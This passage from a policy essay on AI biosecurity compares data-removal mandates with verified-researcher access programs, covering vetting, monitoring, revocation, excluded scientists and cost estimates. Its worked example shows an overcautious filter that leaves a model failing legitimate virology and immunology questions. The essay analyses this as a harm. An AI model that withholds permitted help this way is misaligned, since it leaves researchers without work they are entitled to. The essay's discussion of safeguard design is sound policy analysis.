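An expiry date would make the government justify the rule again. In the earlier five-year projection, where AI's contribution to output kept rising, about 60% of the mandate's cost came in the last two years. If the mandate expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, legislators could use better evidence than they have now to decide whether to accept the cost of those last two years.

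Letting the rule expire is safer for closed models than for open-weight ones, because the government could later restore it and require developers to change the closed models on their servers. If a developer released a dangerous model's weights while the rule was lapsed, nobody could recall the copies. A drafter might therefore let the rule expire automatically for closed models but keep it in force for open-weight models until the agency had completed a review.

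### How a badly written rule could fail

Suppose a law requires developers to remove any information that "could assist" in making a biological weapon. It sets a fine of $10,000 for each document they miss and no penalty for removing too much. If a document is worth 10 cents to the developer, deleting it makes financial sense whenever the chance of a fine is more than

$0.10 ÷ $10,000 = 1 in 100,000.

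Under this definition, the developer's lawyers can't rule out a 1 in 100,000 chance for almost any virology paper, so the developer removes most of them, along with much of the immunology literature. A clear definition would let the developer be confident that a paper on a tomato virus was safe to keep.

The developer then reports the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous questions and a test of 1,000 permitted ones, 50 of them about virology and immunology. The scores in this example are invented.

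| Share answered correctly | No filter | Narrow filter | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions | 80% | 45% | 42% |
| Permitted virology and immunology | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| Other permitted biology | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| All permitted questions | 90% | 90% | 87% |

If the regulator sees only the first and last rows for the unfiltered and cautious models, the rule looks like a success, because accuracy on hazardous questions has nearly halved and the score on permitted biology has fallen by only three points. The other figures show that a narrow filter would have achieved almost the same security. The extra caution lowered the hazardous score by another three points and the virology and immunology score by 36.

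A virologist complains to the developer that its model keeps giving her wrong answers about immune escape. Support staff can't restore the knowledge, because the model was never trained on it. The regulator has no procedure for hearing her case, and the developer uses the same filter for its next model. Complaints eventually decline because virologists have stopped asking the model about viruses.

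## Giving verified researchers access

The virologist in that example has no alternative because the developer built one model for everybody. The developer could instead offer a restricted model to the public and a fuller one to verified researchers. Verified access is the main alternative to removing knowledge for everyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic already offer it for biology.

### From application to withdrawal

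OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for organizations that want fuller use of the company's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organization. They must also describe the planned research, which has to fit the organization's mission. Vaccine development, diagnostics, public health work and supervised teaching can qualify.

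The organization itself needs a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against insiders who might abuse their access, and a named person who oversees use of the program. If it suspects misuse or a break-in, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

After approval, scientists still can't use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized life-science model, until an owner or administrator at their organization accepts the terms and prices, authorizes activation, and then grants them individual access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that one laboratory's approval does not cover the rest of its university just because they share a university email address.

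OpenAI then monitors use of the model through automated classifiers, signals from the account and the organization, and sometimes specialist review, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Reviewers can compare a laboratory's activity with its approved purpose. If a group approved for cancer research began asking about poxviruses, for example, reviewers could ask why before deciding whether to act. OpenAI can also narrow or revoke an organization's access. Because the model stays on OpenAI's servers, revocation works even if the user objects.

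Organizations must report changes to their plans, and OpenAI can demand more documents at any time. A legal program would probably add a fixed renewal date, like the three-year limit on the FBI's security risk assessments for select agent researchers.

### What exists in late 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Access has two levels. Discovery covers everyday work such as analyzing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. Only a limited set of organizations can use its newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

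| Program | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | OpenAI's mainline models for biology |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery and Research | Eligible organizations worldwide | Specialized models, with two levels of safeguards |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind at no charge, but not through the programming interface |
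| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, starting with US organizations | Claude models with safeguards designed for professional research |

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model still refuses requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI doesn't run automated filters that block this model's answers in real time, and relies mainly on vetting who gets access. On a private test of laboratory work, the model scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for the general GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 did better on a test of virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology. A virologist may therefore gain more from the looser safeguards than from the extra training.

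Anthropic uses one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, still diverts life-science research to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5.1 can help approved users with such research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company set up a biology program for approved users with the US government and enrolled its first participants. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, but Anthropic was working with the government to admit more in the US and abroad. Its successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also open only to vetted organizations.

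The benefit of approval could be large. In laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 targets did so, compared with the 10 to 15% typical in the field. Anthropic didn't report a comparable figure for the model that unapproved biologists would get instead, so this result doesn't show how much they lose.

Neither company appears to have published how many biologists it has admitted or rejected, or how long they waited. OpenAI has published some figures for a separate program that gives academics in many fields free access to its ordinary models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, by August 10, 2026. The first group had 10,000 places, which OpenAI decided to fill by lottery. In November the company expanded the program to as many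 as 200,000 researchers (OpenAI, *Broadening access to AI for scientists*). Part of the demand was for a free product, so the figures are weak evidence of demand for restricted biology. But they show that applicants can outnumber places even when nobody has to assess whether a project is dangerous.

### Who should do the checking

The developer is the obvious candidate to decide who gets access, since it can see how people use the model and cut off their access immediately. It can also match the safeguards to what each new model can do. But it has a commercial interest in approving large customers, and a scientist who wants to use three companies' models may have to pass three reviews.

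Universities know their own staff and projects far better than AI developers do. A biosafety committee that has already reviewed a virologist's experiment could confirm that her questions to the model match it. Universities may be reluctant to report their own researchers, though, and a committee that fears blame may block anything unusual.

A government agency could check criminal records and intelligence that a company can't see. It could also issue one approval that every developer had to accept, and a researcher it turned down could appeal to an independent tribunal. But access could then change with foreign policy. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably determine users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out, as ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science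 Launch Test the New Rules* reported. The government was concerned about the models finding software flaws, not about biology, and it later lifted the restrictions.

Better identity records would have spared the American users in that case. They would also have made it easier to exclude only the foreigners.

A third party, such as a nonprofit, could offer a single application without putting a company or a government in charge. It would still need money, legal protection and access to the developers' logs, and developers might not accept its judgment about their own models. Dividing the work seems more promising. A government could check the person, a university could vouch for the project, and the developer could monitor use. Anthropic's partnership with the US government is a step in this direction, but Anthropic hasn't explained in detail how the two divide the decisions.

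### Managed access to biological models and data

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, has proposed a similar system for biological foundation models and other specialized tools. Its January 2026 framework, written by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello and summarized in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), has four levels of risk. A tool that predicts how proteins interact might be at the lowest level, while a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with laboratory measurements might be at the highest. The checks range from none to documentation of the specific project and oversight by the user's institution.

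The checks also depend on how users access the tool. A developer that keeps the model on its own server can monitor use and maintain safeguards, so it can safely admit more people than if it handed out the weights. Carter and Butchello's case studies suggest this is hard in practice because developers have few established resources for judging risk or running such a service. Writing for NTI, Yassif said its next steps were to define the risk levels more precisely and help build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

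NTI also supports controls on the data used to train future models. Yassif argues that most of those data don't exist yet, so governments can restrict new datasets without trying to delete what is already online. She thinks trying to delete it would probably be futile and could harm public health. These controls would have a much narrower aim than a removal mandate.

For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where scientists can analyze data without downloading them. A vaccine researcher would send her program to the system, which would run it on viral measurements. Someone would check the results for sensitive information before releasing them to her. The computers would have no incoming internet connection, and she couldn't download the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

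Hospitals and health agencies already share medical records this way, through systems such as OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these systems haven't been used for large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters. A researcher would also have to wait for the output check each time she revised her analysis. That might be tolerable for a yearlong project but very frustrating for exploratory work, where she changes her mind several times a day.

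Bloomfield and colleagues suggest other safeguards for data that researchers can download. A provider could limit how much each person downloads, watch for a large download shortly before someone leaves a job, or plant fake records that reveal a theft when someone opens them. These measures can catch suspicious behavior without anyone reading the researchers' work.

### What an identity check can't establish

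Larry Wayne Harris used a faked letterhead to buy plague bacteria, and a competent check of his institution would have stopped him. If the FBI was right that the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters came from a federal laboratory, such a check would not have stopped whoever mailed them, because people there had permission to work with the spores.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had flagged roughly 35 research efforts, some of them by working scientists, which suggests how often a developer may face the harder kind of case. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the company cut off one group after the group's behavior raised alarms. Many of these people could presumably have produced a genuine passport, a university address and a plausible research plan. A reviewer would know who was asking, but not whether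 the work was meant for a vaccine, a secret weapons program or both.

A research plan isn't much help in deciding who should get access, because plans for legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Scientists developed captopril, a common blood pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

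Verification still has security benefits. It makes fake accounts harder to create, links a person's requests over time and gives investigators a name. Knowing that their employer could see the records might also deter some scientists from misuse. These benefits are greatest against outsiders and novices. If the main danger comes from trained people with real jobs, verified access loses more of the security that removal would provide, and the developer has to rely on monitoring.

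Monitoring after the fact is a weaker defense when the model answers immediately, because an approved user of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could get useful help before a reviewer noticed a problem, unless the model itself refused. Keeping real-time blocks for the most dangerous requests would reduce this risk, but it would also bring back some mistaken refusals for the people the program is supposed to help.

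### Who gets left out

Programs that rely on institutions to vouch for researchers are hardest on people who don't have one. An independent bioinformatician may do excellent work on viral evolution but have no committee to vouch for her. Students depend on their supervisors, since only the head of a laboratory or a designated lead can apply for the Rosalind Academic Plan. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a similar rule for the company's general laboratory plan, though that plan doesn't unlock the restricted biology models. Letting established scientists sponsor independent researchers would help, but it would favor people who already have connections.

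A small company counts as an institution, but it may not have enough staff to satisfy the rules. OpenAI's insider-risk controls include separating the duties of people with privileged access, which a three-person diagnostics company can't easily do. The company also can't build GPT-Rosalind into a service for customers, because approval for the programming interface covers only internal research tools.

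Country rules matter even more. A Ugandan university can request GPT-Rosalind through a business agreement, but it can't use the free academic plan, which is only for American universities. Scientists in countries that the US government distrusts may have no way to get access. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, because users linked to such countries routinely evaded its access controls. But a new flu strain may first appear in one of those countries.

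Excluded scientists and attackers can both use open-weight models instead, so a strict nationality rule might do little to hinder research or improve security. Excluding scientists would hinder their research much more if a removal mandate also covered open-weight models.

### Outbreaks, confidentiality and the power to refuse

An outbreak team can't wait months for approval. The simplest remedy is to approve public health laboratories before they need access. OpenAI has a separate route for selected government bodies, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers of defensive tools. But the first laboratory to encounter a new virus may not already be approved. A program could give it 30 days of access, with closer monitoring, if an approved laboratory vouches for it.

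Monitoring also raises a confidentiality problem, because scientists are wary of revealing ideas before they publish or patent them. Even an application for access may disclose a whole research program. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but the privacy arrangements for large customers don't automatically apply to its academic plan. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* says the company generally requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, but exempts some organizations.

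Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and normally leaves any human review to the customer. This should reassure a drug company that doesn't want an AI developer reading its plans. It is less reassuring when the laboratory is the threat, because the people reviewing suspicious activity might be the ones responsible for it. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy might be better for the most sensitive work.

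This gives a few companies considerable power over which biology gets done. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or end access at its "sole discretion", without a refund. A virologist could lose the model halfway through a project because of a real danger, a misunderstanding or the company's fear of bad publicity. A law could require companies to give written reasons and to adopt the deadlines and neutral arbiter that Bloomfield and colleagues want for restricted data. In an emergency, the company would still have to suspend access before the researcher could appeal.

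### How much of the loss access would recover

In the cost estimate, *r* is the share of lost help that researchers recover, which a verified-access program might change. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 virologists and other specialists are eligible, 60% apply and the program approves 80% of applicants, giving 4,800 people access. If they wait 13 weeks, they have the fuller model for three quarters of the first year.

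Researchers without access recover 30% of the lost help from papers and other tools, as in the middle case. Those with access recover 90%, because safeguards still block some of their questions. The average for the first year is

*r* = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.52.

| Scenario | Average *r* | Specialists' yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 0.30 | $175 million |
| First year, as above | 0.52 | $121 million |
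| First year, with a two-week wait | 0.58 | $106 million |
| First year, with 90% applying | 0.62 | $94 million |
| Later years, with no new wait | 0.59 | $103 million |

If each of the 6,000 applicants spends 20 hours on paperwork at $125 an hour, the total cost is $15 million. The program still has a net benefit of $39 million in its first year. Persuading more people to apply helps more than faster approval does, and the benefit of those additional applications continues after the first year.

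In the earlier estimate, verified access might raise *r* to 0.7. With these numbers, that would require two thirds of all specialists to have access throughout the year. If the program approved 80% of applicants, about 83% of specialists would have to apply. A program that required less paperwork or accepted more kinds of institutions might reach that level, but one limited to large American organizations would not.

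An average also doesn't show who benefits. In later years each approved specialist loses $2,500 a year, while each of the 5,200 without approval still loses $17,500. Those 5,200 would probably include most of the independent researchers and people at poorly funded institutions.

The program helps researchers in adjoining fields even less. In the middle case, an immunologist or cell biologist loses $1,050 a year, and access would recover $900 of it. Applying takes $2,500 worth of her time, so she wouldn't apply. But if one application covered a laboratory of ten people, the paperwork would cost $250 per person and be worth doing. Because adjoining fields account for over half of the total loss, approving whole laboratories could reduce it more than shortening the wait for virologists.

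### Why open weights rule this out

A developer that publishes a model's weights can ask people to prove who they are before they download the file, but it can't cancel their access afterward. An approved scientist can share the file, or a thief can copy it from her computer. One leaked copy is enough to make the model available to everyone, so even a very good identity check only delays the spread.

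A developer could publish a filtered model and keep a fuller one on its own server for verified users. This would work for a large company, but university groups often can't afford the server and get little professional reward for running one. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on tenure committees, explains that those committees took years to start valuing open-source software and mostly wouldn't give similar credit for releasing a model with restricted access. Funders could help by paying for shared servers and counting such a release as a publication.
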